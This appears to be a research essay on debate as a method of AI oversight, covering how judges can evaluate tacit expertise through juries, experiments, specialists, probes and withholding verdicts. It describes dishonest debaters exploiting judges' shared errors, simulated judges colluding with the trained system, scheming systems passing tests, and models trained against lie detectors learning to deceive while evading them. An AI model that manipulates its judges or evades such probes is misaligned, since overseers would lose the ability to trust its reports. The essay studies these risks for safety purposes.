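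Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar results from a much smaller model. After training, it correctly predicted which of two ideas would do better on a particular benchmark 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without that training. Their dataset leaves out pairs with nearly equal scores, which would have been the hardest to predict.

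| Question | Experts | Laypeople | Untrained AI models | AI models trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a social science finding replicate? | 71–73% | 59–67% | – | – |
| Which summary gives the real neuroscience result? | 63% | – | 81% | – |
| Which of two AI ideas worked better? (45 pairs) | 49% | – | – | 64% |
| Which of two AI ideas worked better? (1,585 pairs) | – | – | 52% | 77% |
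| Which of two AI ideas worked better? (869 other pairs) | – | – | 61% | 77% |

The models that predicted best gave a verdict without explaining it. Wen and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4.1 to give only a verdict and others to write out their reasoning first. The verdict-only version scored 77.0 per cent and the others about 48 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap to the quality of the explanations, which GPT-4.1 had written itself when its predictions were still close to chance. Mule and colleagues used better explanations, including some by GPT-5, and then rewarded their model for reasoning that led to correct predictions. That model reached 71.35 per cent, about six points below the model that gave only a verdict.

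A debater built on such a model could therefore be good at predicting results but become less accurate when it has to justify its predictions. Its verdict would be some evidence even without an argument. If errors are equally common in both directions, a verdict from a predictor that is right 77 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. A favourable verdict would then raise a prior of 30 per cent to 59 per cent, but a prior of 10 per cent only to 27 per cent. These figures apply to predictions the model makes before anyone assigns it a side.

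### Beauty as a guide to truth

Physicists and mathematicians often explain their taste by calling an idea beautiful. The physicist Paul Dirac argued in a 1963 article that beauty in an equation mattered more than agreement with experiment. His example was Erwin Schrödinger, who found an elegant equation for the electron and put it aside because it gave the wrong spectrum for hydrogen. According to Dirac, the equation had failed only because nobody yet knew that electrons have spin, so Schrödinger should have trusted it. Dirac's own equation for the electron implied the existence of antimatter, which experimenters found in 1932.

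Henri Poincaré thought that a mathematician's unconscious mind produces many combinations of ideas and that a sense of elegance selects the few that reach consciousness. But he noted in *Science and Method* (1908) that when one of his sudden inspirations turned out to be false, it was nearly always an idea that would have been elegant if true. On his account, elegance helps a mathematician decide what to try to prove, but a proof is still needed to establish whether it is right.

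Successes like Dirac's don't show how reliable the sense of beauty is unless we also count the beautiful ideas that failed. Johannes Kepler fitted the planets' orbits around the five regular solids, and Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether. Both ideas were elegant but wrong. In *Lost in Math* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that her colleagues have made the same mistake of trusting beauty, on a larger scale. Many of them expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the partner particles predicted by supersymmetry, a theory they admired for its mathematical symmetry and for avoiding unexplained numerical coincidences. The collider had found none by the time her book appeared.

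In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister argues that scientists come to find a feature beautiful when theories that have it keep succeeding, a process he calls the aesthetic induction. The resulting taste serves them well as long as new theories resemble the old successes, but misleads them in a scientific revolution, when the successful theory breaks the pattern. Hossenfelder's complaint fits this account, because particle physicists have had few surprising experimental results to correct their taste since the 1970s.

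Researchers have tested whether mathematicians agree about the beauty of proofs. For *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. The answers varied along four main dimensions, which they called aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Ratings of beauty were almost unrelated to ratings of simplicity. For *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2016), they asked mathematicians to rate a single proof and found widespread disagreement on all four dimensions.

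Rentuya Sa and colleagues, including Inglis, got a different result when they asked British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates which of two pieces of mathematics was more beautiful. *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (2023) reports agreement both within and between the groups. The change of method may explain some of the difference, since people who use a rating scale differently can still rank things in the same order.

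Laypeople seem to share some of this sense. In *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty* (2019), Samuel Johnson and Stefan Steinerberger asked people without advanced training how similar four short mathematical arguments were to landscape paintings and pieces of piano music. Their answers agreed more than they would by chance, and they tended to rate the arguments they found beautiful as elegant, profound and clear. The arguments were simple enough for laypeople to follow, so the study can't show whether laypeople would share an expert's feeling about research mathematics.

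None of these studies tested whether beautiful mathematics is more likely to be true. *The Use of Heuristics in Intuitive Mathematical Judgment* (2008) suggests that a sense of beauty can mislead. Rolf Reber and colleagues briefly showed people sums made of dot patterns and asked whether each was correct. People accepted sums with symmetrical patterns more often, although symmetry had no bearing on the answer.

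This puts a judge in a different position from the funding officer, who couldn't tell what the shape of the dip meant. A judge may see clearly that one theory is more elegant than another but not know how well elegance predicts truth in that field. The likelihood ratio depends on how many elegant theories in the field turned out to be false, and the opponent can always name some.

### Letting AI choose the research

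AI systems now write large numbers of research proposals, which also need to be judged. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with the papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. In the literature they cited, the proposals resembled the 2026 papers 26 per cent as much as those papers resembled one another. For ideas, the figure was 18 per cent.

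The models often chose the same problems as human researchers, but much less often the same approaches. An idea that matches no 2026 paper might be original rather than bad, so experts reviewed a sample without knowing which ideas came from AI. They rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap for presentation and the largest for expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst. These ratings measure what experts think will work, but the specialists in Wen and colleagues' test could not predict success at all. Several of the six models were small, fast ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models might do better.

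In a more detailed test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), AI agents carried out the research themselves. The central questions of two unpublished papers each went to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was how to warn users when new kinds of data are making a model less accurate, for models that make predictions from tables of data. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as if for NeurIPS.

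The agents did all the engineering without help, and the authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. They still rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. Neither reviewer separated errors from matters of taste, but their objections can be sorted by what would settle them.

| Objection | Paper | What would settle it |
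|---|---|---|
| It claims that no signal inside the model can help, after testing only a few | Alarm | Comparing the claim with the tests |
| The main text and the appendix describe different methods | Alarm | Reading the two passages |
| Its method repeats published ones | Alarm | Comparing the methods, which takes technical knowledge |
| It may measure a trait by counting the words it trained the model to use | Personality | Measuring the trait in another way |
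| It lacks a comparison with ordinary training data | Personality | Running the comparison |
| The five traits look hand-picked | Personality | Deciding what counts as a good reason for choosing traits |
| It is unclear what problem the approach solves | Personality | Judging what is useful to the field |
| The writing hides what matters | Both | Asking readers, who may differ |

The most serious objections to the alarm paper pointed to errors that a judge could check. A debater could show the judge the two conflicting passages, much as the reviewer in the pull request example pointed the judge to a version number. The case against the personality paper depended more on taste. Its reviewer called the choices of method "bizarre" and thought the results came from decisions made after the fact. "Bizarre" is a specialist's reaction, but a judge could check when the decisions were made, because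 the agents' logs record what they did and when.

The main difficulty was telling fatal faults from minor ones, more than finding faults. The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they listed the fatal faults alongside many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when the experts thought they needed a new approach. In a debate, even if the critic found every fault in the table, the judge would still have to decide which were fatal.

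The verdicts also illustrate the difference between meeting a field's standards and being right. The alarm paper's reviewer wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tested do not work, so he thought the paper's narrow finding was probably right. He rejected the paper because it claimed much more than it had shown and added little that was new.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on the same questions and were co-authors of the study. One said that the agent had missed the point of a paper he had written. But reviewers at NeurIPS 2014 were most reliable on weak papers, so two clear rejections are more believable than two clear acceptances would have been. A repeat of the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The AI reviewers' skill is harder to judge, because a reviewer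 that rejects everything would also have been right about both papers.

### Research that reviewers approve of

Experts could easily see the agents' mistakes. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about research where they couldn't. He distinguishes conceptual research, such as arguments about how a future AI system would behave in conditions nobody can safely test, from ordinary experimental science and from research whose progress is measured by a score. There may be no experiment or formal proof that can settle a conceptual argument, so people have to evaluate it by thinking about it. He suggests automating experimental work first and using it to find out how far to trust AI systems with conceptual research.

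*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that AI errors on fuzzy tasks like these may be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. Waiting for that kind of correction would be unsafe if the mistaken belief were that a powerful AI system is harmless.

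*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers debate as one of several remedies. Debate could break a safety assessment into smaller questions, but some of those would still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next real model. Breaking up the assessment helps only if people judge the smaller questions better than the original one, and it isn't yet known whether they do.

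Combining the answers also takes judgement. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten experiments each have an even chance of exposing a scheming system, never raise a false alarm, and all find nothing. If the experiments are independent, a scheming system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 1,024. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, that the theory has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and that the experiments can't expose anything if it is. A scheming system would then pass all ten about 5 per cent of the time, and the ratio falls to just under 20. A hundred more experiments based on the same theory could not raise it above 20. None of the experiments tests the 5 per cent figure, which is an expert's estimate of how likely the theory is to be wrong.

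## What besides argument could inform the judge?

A judge would hear the same 5 per cent estimate whether the expert was right or wrong. Debate rules alone cannot fix this when skilled debaters can lie without putting themselves at a disadvantage. The judge needs information that depends on the truth and that the debaters do not control. It could come from training the judge, from other people, from later events or from the AI model's internal workings. A judge who still lacks such information could decline to give a verdict.

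### Teaching the judge

The funding officer could study a few hundred old resistance curves, each labelled with what a technician found after redoing the contacts, and then rule on the dip. Such training can work quickly, as it did for the novices who read a one-page sheet on chick sexing. Someone other than the debaters needs to choose the curves and establish their causes, because a dishonest debater could pick the few bad contacts that produced sudden jumps. Even a dishonest debater who can't choose the curves can look for questions on which what the officer learned from them is misleading.

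Teaching judges to notice manipulation looks less promising. In the detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues found that judges who alluded to a bias in the debate sided with the biased debater in 8 of 13 cases. The share was about the same, 104 of 162, among judges who mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in the reasoning. Judges who identified a flaw sided with the biased debater in 9 of 19 cases. Noticing a bias doesn't seem to protect judges from it, though the numbers are small and these judges had no training.

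An AI system may have learned from far more cases than the officer could ever study. Paul Christiano's *Learning the Prior* (2020) proposes turning what the data teaches into notes that people can use. A model searches for notes z that do well on two counts: how plausible people find them before seeing the data, and how well people predict the known cases when they rely on them. It looks for the notes that maximise

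log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where xᵢ is a past case and yᵢ its known answer. People then use the winning notes to answer new questions, and a second model learns to imitate their answers so that they don't have to answer every question themselves.

Beth Barnes explained the idea in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021) with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the training photographs is standing on snow, an ordinary classifier may learn to recognise snow. The note "snow means husky" fits those photographs as well as a description of the dog does, but people find it much less plausible.

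The same method could overturn the officer's false belief. Suppose that under one set of notes, an abrupt drop with a gradual recovery points to a bad contact, and under another, it points to a real change in the film. The officer initially finds the second set 1,000 times more plausible. Following either set, the officer would give an 80 per cent probability to the cause it favours. If eight of ten old curves with this shape came from bad contacts, the first set fits the data better by a factor of (0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / (0.2⁸ × 0.8²) = 4⁶ = 4,096. Combined with the officer's initial odds, this makes the first set about four times as probable as the second.

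This assumes that the skill can be written down in a form people can use. Christiano allows for notes too long for anyone to read, which people would consult using a method like debate, but that brings back the problems of debate. If the skill is hard to describe, the notes must either leave some of it out or be almost as long as the data.

A dishonest debater can exploit whatever the data leaves open. For example, it could propose the first set of notes with "except in new materials near 40 kelvin" added. If the archive contains no such films, both versions fit it equally well, and the officer has to choose between them by judging which is more plausible. Both posts are proposals and report no experiments.

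### Calling a specialist

The officer could instead send the final claim, the curve and the notebook to an experienced experimenter and adopt the experimenter's answer. Debate would still be useful because it would have narrowed the dispute to one claim worth an expert's time. The officer would need some reason to trust the experimenter, such as a track record on similar curves.

Consulting specialists throughout training would take a lot of their time. If 100,000 debates each took a specialist five minutes, they would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work. Developers would therefore train a model to imitate the specialist. UK AISI points out that this works only if the people being imitated make few systematic errors and the imitation adds few of its own. It worries most that a simulated judge could deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion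 with the system being trained.

Specialists can also disagree. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* recommends choosing and training judges carefully but says this is unlikely to be enough. A dishonest debater could exploit disagreement by influencing which specialist gets the question, so someone neutral would have to choose. For example, the debaters' wording of the final claim might determine whether a dispute about the dip goes to a theorist who studies changes of electronic state or to a technician who repairs contacts.

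Consulting a specialist fails when no human has the expertise. If an AI system learned to read curves that no experimenter can read, for example, no specialist could confirm its judgement. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list "expertise-limited verification" among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and found that the human evaluators had probably contributed knowledge that the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so past successes may make the bottleneck look less serious than it is.

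### Allowing for a judge who is wrong

If nobody can supply a better judge, developers could design the debate to tolerate mistakes. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), UK AISI drafted one for an AI system that does AI research at the company that built it. The draft excludes questions that involve value judgements, but the system's work includes prioritising and designing research directions, which takes research taste.

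The draft compares the trained system with an imaginary procedure, M, which would work through every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about each line. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers as M with a small fraction of the computation. M's answers can be no better than its judges, so the draft assumes "good human input", meaning judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they face in debates. Training should average out random errors but not systematic ones.

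Developers could run trial debates to look for systematic errors. In mathematics they could compare the verdicts with known answers, though good results there may not carry over to other fields. Elsewhere they could check only whether judgements look reasonable and avoid known biases. The officer's belief that faults look like random noise would probably pass that check, since it sounds reasonable and isn't a known bias. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. It also accepts that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples, in which case debate would answer fewer questions.

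Geoffrey Irving's May 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* tries to use a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. Alice argues for a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the human answers to questions of his choice, up to a fraction ε of all questions. With ideal players, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives any set of mistakes within that limit.

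Under this rule, Alice loses whichever answer she gives about the dip. If she correctly says that it is an artefact and relies on its shape, Bob can mark every question about the shape of resistance dips, because such questions are rare, and answer "no" to them all. If she says that the dip is real, which is plausible but false, Bob can overwrite the officer's mistaken agreement, so she no longer wins. To prove the truth, Alice would need further support that Bob could not also mark within his limit, such as a photograph of the cracked contact.

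The effect of the limit ε depends on whether it is measured over the questions people normally meet or over those that debaters steer them towards. If one ordinary question in 10,000 concerns such dips, Bob can mark every one of them with an ε of 1 per cent of ordinary questions. But if half of all debates end at questions about dips, with an ε of 1 per cent of the questions in debates he can mark only a fiftieth of the questions about dips.

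A rule that marks questions is also too large for Bob to write out. UK AISI therefore suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. The judge asks Cliff about each question separately, resetting him each time, and tests him on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. Cliff would have to anticipate a great deal, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

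In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment, when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the human ones. Irving replied that where a larger team with more time and expertise would be more accurate, its answers can show roughly how often ordinary judges are wrong. This doesn't help with a judgement that no team can make. Irving also suggested that developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, and then lower it slightly, though he conceded that this "isn't amazing". This method finds the most caution that still allows useful work, which may be less than developers need.

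A comment on the post raised another difficulty with an imaginary oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, Bob can mark every question relevant to it, because these are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs. The oracle then doesn't help Alice. A dishonest Bob could do the same to any truth that rests on a narrow kind of evidence, as tacit judgements often do.

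Developers can make better use of a judge's verdicts when they know what mistake the judge is making. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling what evaluators believe in order to interpret their feedback. For example, if the officer calls every smooth dip real, whatever caused it, then the officer's verdict on this smooth dip is no evidence of whether it is real. A dishonest debater could still exploit any false belief missing from the model.

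### Juries

A jury combines several verdicts, usually by a vote. This assumes that jurors make different mistakes. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for ways to stop debaters exploiting systematic errors. As Carro and colleagues describe their argument, varied juries might help, but a majority vote preserves any error that most jurors share, however many jurors there are. They leave open how to weigh jurors' confidence, how varied a jury should be, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether people and AI models should sit together.

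Among other early results, Carro and colleagues found that confidence-weighted votes did best. But their debaters argued fixed statements, and average accuracy on those does not show how a jury performs on the worst claims that debaters could steer it towards. Voudouris, Witte and Akata think it is crucial to know this.

AI juries are cheap enough to use in training, but their members make similar mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. If each pair of votes has the same correlation r, then by the usual formula, averaging n votes is equivalent to averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Nine votes are equivalent to two when r is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited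 number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.44, or about 2.3, independent ones.

*SLMJury* (2026) found almost no benefit from combining the best of a group of small models to judge whether answers were correct. The best three-member jury scored 89.61 per cent, 0.06 points above the best single judge. *SLMJury* notes that a more varied panel might do better, but choosing one would require knowing in advance which questions each judge gets wrong.

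A dishonest debater would aim for whatever mistake most jurors share. Nine funding officers who learned the same physics at school will probably misread the dip in the same way and outvote the one experimenter on the jury, because a majority vote gives no extra weight to a juror who knows something the others don't.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find such a minority. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it isn't the most popular one.

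When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes because they know it is a large and historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this tend to expect most others to get it wrong. So both groups predict many yes votes, and "no" gets more votes than predicted.

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65 per cent would say yes if it were not. Everyone knows these two figures and starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, people whose own information points to yes think there is a 58 per cent chance that Philadelphia is the capital. They predict a yes vote of 0.58 × 90 + 0.42 × 65, or about 80 per cent. People whose information points to no think the chance is 22 per cent and predict a yes vote of about 71 per cent. Because 65 per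 cent of people are in the first group, the average prediction is about 76 per cent.

The actual yes vote is 65 per cent, so "no" gets 35 per cent. The method picks "no" because people predicted it would get only 24 per cent. If Philadelphia had been the capital, the yes vote would have been 90 per cent against an average prediction of about 79, and the method would have picked "yes". Each person predicts the yes vote by averaging 65 and 90, so every prediction lies between the two and the true answer always gets more votes than predicted.

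Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Across all the questions, it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The last two subjects involve a trained eye, so this is some evidence that the method can find judgements people can't easily explain.

Later tests were less impressive. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "Surprisingly Popular" Method Yield Accurate Crowd Predictions?*, applied the method to football games, basketball games and the 2018 American midterm elections. Among participants who had shown expertise on an objective test, it did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions. Tom Wilkening, Marcellin Martinie and Piers Howe (2022), in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, noted that the original method doesn't always give more weight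 to better-informed people. Their modified version, which also uses people's confidence, did better on 500 problems.

The method also becomes fragile when few jurors are experts. A jury might have 90 funding officers, who all call the dip real, and ten experimenters, who all call it an artefact. The experimenters predict that 80 per cent of jurors will say "real". If the officers predict 95 per cent, the average prediction is 93.5 per cent. The actual vote for "real" is lower, at 90 per cent, so "artefact" wins. If the officers predict 85 per cent, the average is 84.5 per cent, which is below the actual vote, so "real" wins. The verdict depends on how much agreement the officers expect, which may have nothing to do with the film.

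A dishonest debater could exploit this by telling the jury that most people will fall for its opponent's story about bad contacts. Jurors who believe this will predict fewer votes for "real", so "real" will look surprisingly popular. Organisers could collect the predictions before the debate, but jurors would then have to predict votes without knowing the arguments. If no juror can read the curve, the jury also has no informed minority.

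### Waiting for the result

An experiment can check a judgement that no juror can make. The debaters turn the judgement into a prediction, someone tests it, and the result determines the reward. The film in the dispute about the dip has degraded, but the laboratory could make another and attach fresh contacts. Suppose the dip would reappear 90 per cent of the time if it were a property of the material, and 5 per cent of the time if a contact had caused it. If it doesn't reappear, the likelihood ratio in favour of an artefact is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and the officer's probability of an artefact rises from 30 to 80 per cent.

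The opponent could then reply that the new film has a slightly different composition. If the officer believes that a real dip would have disappeared half the time for that reason, the ratio falls to 1.9 and the probability to 45 per cent, so the wrong answer wins. To prevent this, the judge should make both debaters commit to these figures before the measurement. A dishonest debater may still propose a test that both answers would pass, or steer the debate towards a claim nobody can test for years.

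Making a new film might take weeks, so developers could test only a small sample of debates. Suppose a debater gains 1 point for a lie that the judge believes, and developers test 2 per cent of debates at random. If a test always exposes the lie and the debater then loses L points, the average score from lying is 0.98 − 0.02L, which is negative only if the penalty is more than 49 points. With a penalty that large, a few debates would dominate the training, and one faulty experiment could do a lot of damage.

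Feedback is slowest for research taste, since it can take years to learn whether a direction was worth pursuing. Developers could use research finished after a model's training data ends, because the results are already available to them but not to the model. They could also train the model on predictions that can be checked sooner, hoping that the skill carries over. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it might learn to design an experiment that shows whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model learns to predict something other than honesty.

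Developers can't measure how well the skill carried over if they can't evaluate the harder task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes two possible solutions, a theory that reliably predicts how training generalises or a better way of evaluating the harder task, possibly through debate. Using debate would be circular if developers trained on predictions because debate couldn't settle the question.

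### Looking inside the model

If the debaters are copies of a model that recognises a bad contact, the model's internal activity may contain the answer even when one copy argues the opposite. Researchers look for it with probes, simple classifiers that use a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to estimate the probability that a statement is true or that the model is lying. Unlike cross-examination, probes don't depend on what a debater chooses to say. Li and colleagues' lower bound doesn't rule out this approach, because their proof treats human judgement, not the AI model, as the black box.

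A probe could report something other than what the model believes. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). If people label the training statements, a probe that learns "what a person would believe" fits the labels as well as one that learns "what the model knows". The two probes give different answers when the truth is counterintuitive to people, as it is for the dip.

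Alex Mallen and colleagues tested part of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) by training models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Their best probe recovered 89 per cent of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train it. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the probe on the hard questions because they already knew the answers.

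In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* that their probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of a model's deceptive responses, with a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. They still considered the probes too weak to be a robust defence. Later that year, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues tested lie detectors on more varied lies in *Liars' Bench*. The detectors systematically missed some kinds, especially lies that, like a false verdict on the dip, cannot be identified from the transcript alone.

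Using a probe to set a debater's rewards can reward the debater for evading the probe. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector could produce models that deceived more than 85 per cent of the time while escaping detection. When the detector caught enough lies, or the training kept the model close to its original behaviour, one of their methods produced honest models. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found both outcomes in a coding task in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). Some of their models evaded the detector by adding a justification for cheating, and debaters get constant practice at producing justifications.

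A probe is therefore safer as evidence for the judge than as a training target, although rewarding a model based on verdicts that rely on the probe creates some of the same pressure to evade it. The judge also needs to know how often the probe is right about tacit judgements, but the published accuracy rates come from lies about facts that researchers could check. Even a perfect probe would show only what the model believes, and the model might have misread the curve.

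### Giving no verdict

A judge with none of this help could decline to choose. Prover-estimator debate already gives no answer to unstable questions, but that rule wouldn't exclude the debate about the dip, because that debate rests on a single claim.

The judge could withhold a verdict when their confidence is low. Carro and colleagues tried this on verdicts from people who had read a debate on the question. Overall, 61.3 per cent of the verdicts were correct. Keeping only those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75 per cent, but left 27.6 per cent of the verdicts. About 56 per cent of the discarded verdicts were also correct.

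A judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether a tacit judgement is beyond them. Suppose the dip is not real, and officers withhold a verdict when they are less than 75 per cent sure. An officer who is 70 per cent sure that the dip is real would withhold, but one who is 90 per cent sure would give the wrong verdict. Judges would therefore keep ruling against the most counterintuitive truths. A better test is whether the debaters could have made the same case if the opposite answer had been true. If they could, the judge has learned nothing from the last step and should withhold a verdict.

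Suppose a debater scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 when there is no verdict. If the debaters are skilled and the judge follows this test, the debater defending the true answer gets the following scores.

| Can the judge check the final claim? | Judge must choose | Judge may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1 |
| No, and the truth is the more plausible answer | 1 | 0 |
| No, and the truth is counterintuitive | −1 | 0 |

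Suppose the plausible answer is right on 90 per cent of the questions the judge can't check. True answers to those questions then score 0.8 on average if the judge must give a verdict, and 0 if the judge withholds it. But when verdicts are forced, a capable debater would learn to give the plausible answer every time, and so be wrong whenever the truth is counterintuitive. Withholding verdicts removes that incentive without adding one to tell the truth. On these questions the model keeps its earlier habits or carries over what it learned from questions the judge could check. If it used to recognise bad contacts and say so, it may continue to.

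A debater free to choose its answer will also learn to avoid such claims. It gets no reward for saying "a bad contact caused the dip", whereas "the room-temperature tests can't rule out a fault in the cold" is true, checkable and likely to win. Training would favour the weaker statement even when the model has high confidence in the stronger one. The officer would get accurate remarks about the tests but no answer to the question.

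Dishonest debaters can exploit the option too, because a debater about to lose gains a point by forcing a stalemate. In the dispute over the pull request, the coder could respond to the version number by saying that any experienced engineer can see the difference doesn't matter here. If the judge accepts that only an expert could settle this, the coder avoids losing. If dishonest debaters succeed at this in a fraction f of the debates the judge could have settled, the average score for telling the truth falls from 1 to 1 − f, and the average score for lying rises from −1 to −(1 − f). Telling the truth still scores higher unless f reaches 1, but the training signal is weaker and users get fewer answers.

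The judge could penalise any debater who introduces a claim that nobody present can check. That would discourage the coder, but in the debate about the dip it would punish the honest debater, who raised the shape of the curve because it was the right thing to look at.

Sending a random sample of the undecided debates to a specialist or an experiment would work better. If this correctly settled a share q of the undecided debates, an honest debater would score q on average and a dishonest one −q, even if the judge decided none of the debates. Developers would no longer need a penalty of 49 points, because a lie would score nothing in the debates they didn't test. Settling one debate in 50 would favour the truth, though only slightly. Dishonest debaters would have most to gain from claims that no specialist or experiment can settle, such as the claim that a theory about scheming has a 5 per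 cent chance of being wrong.
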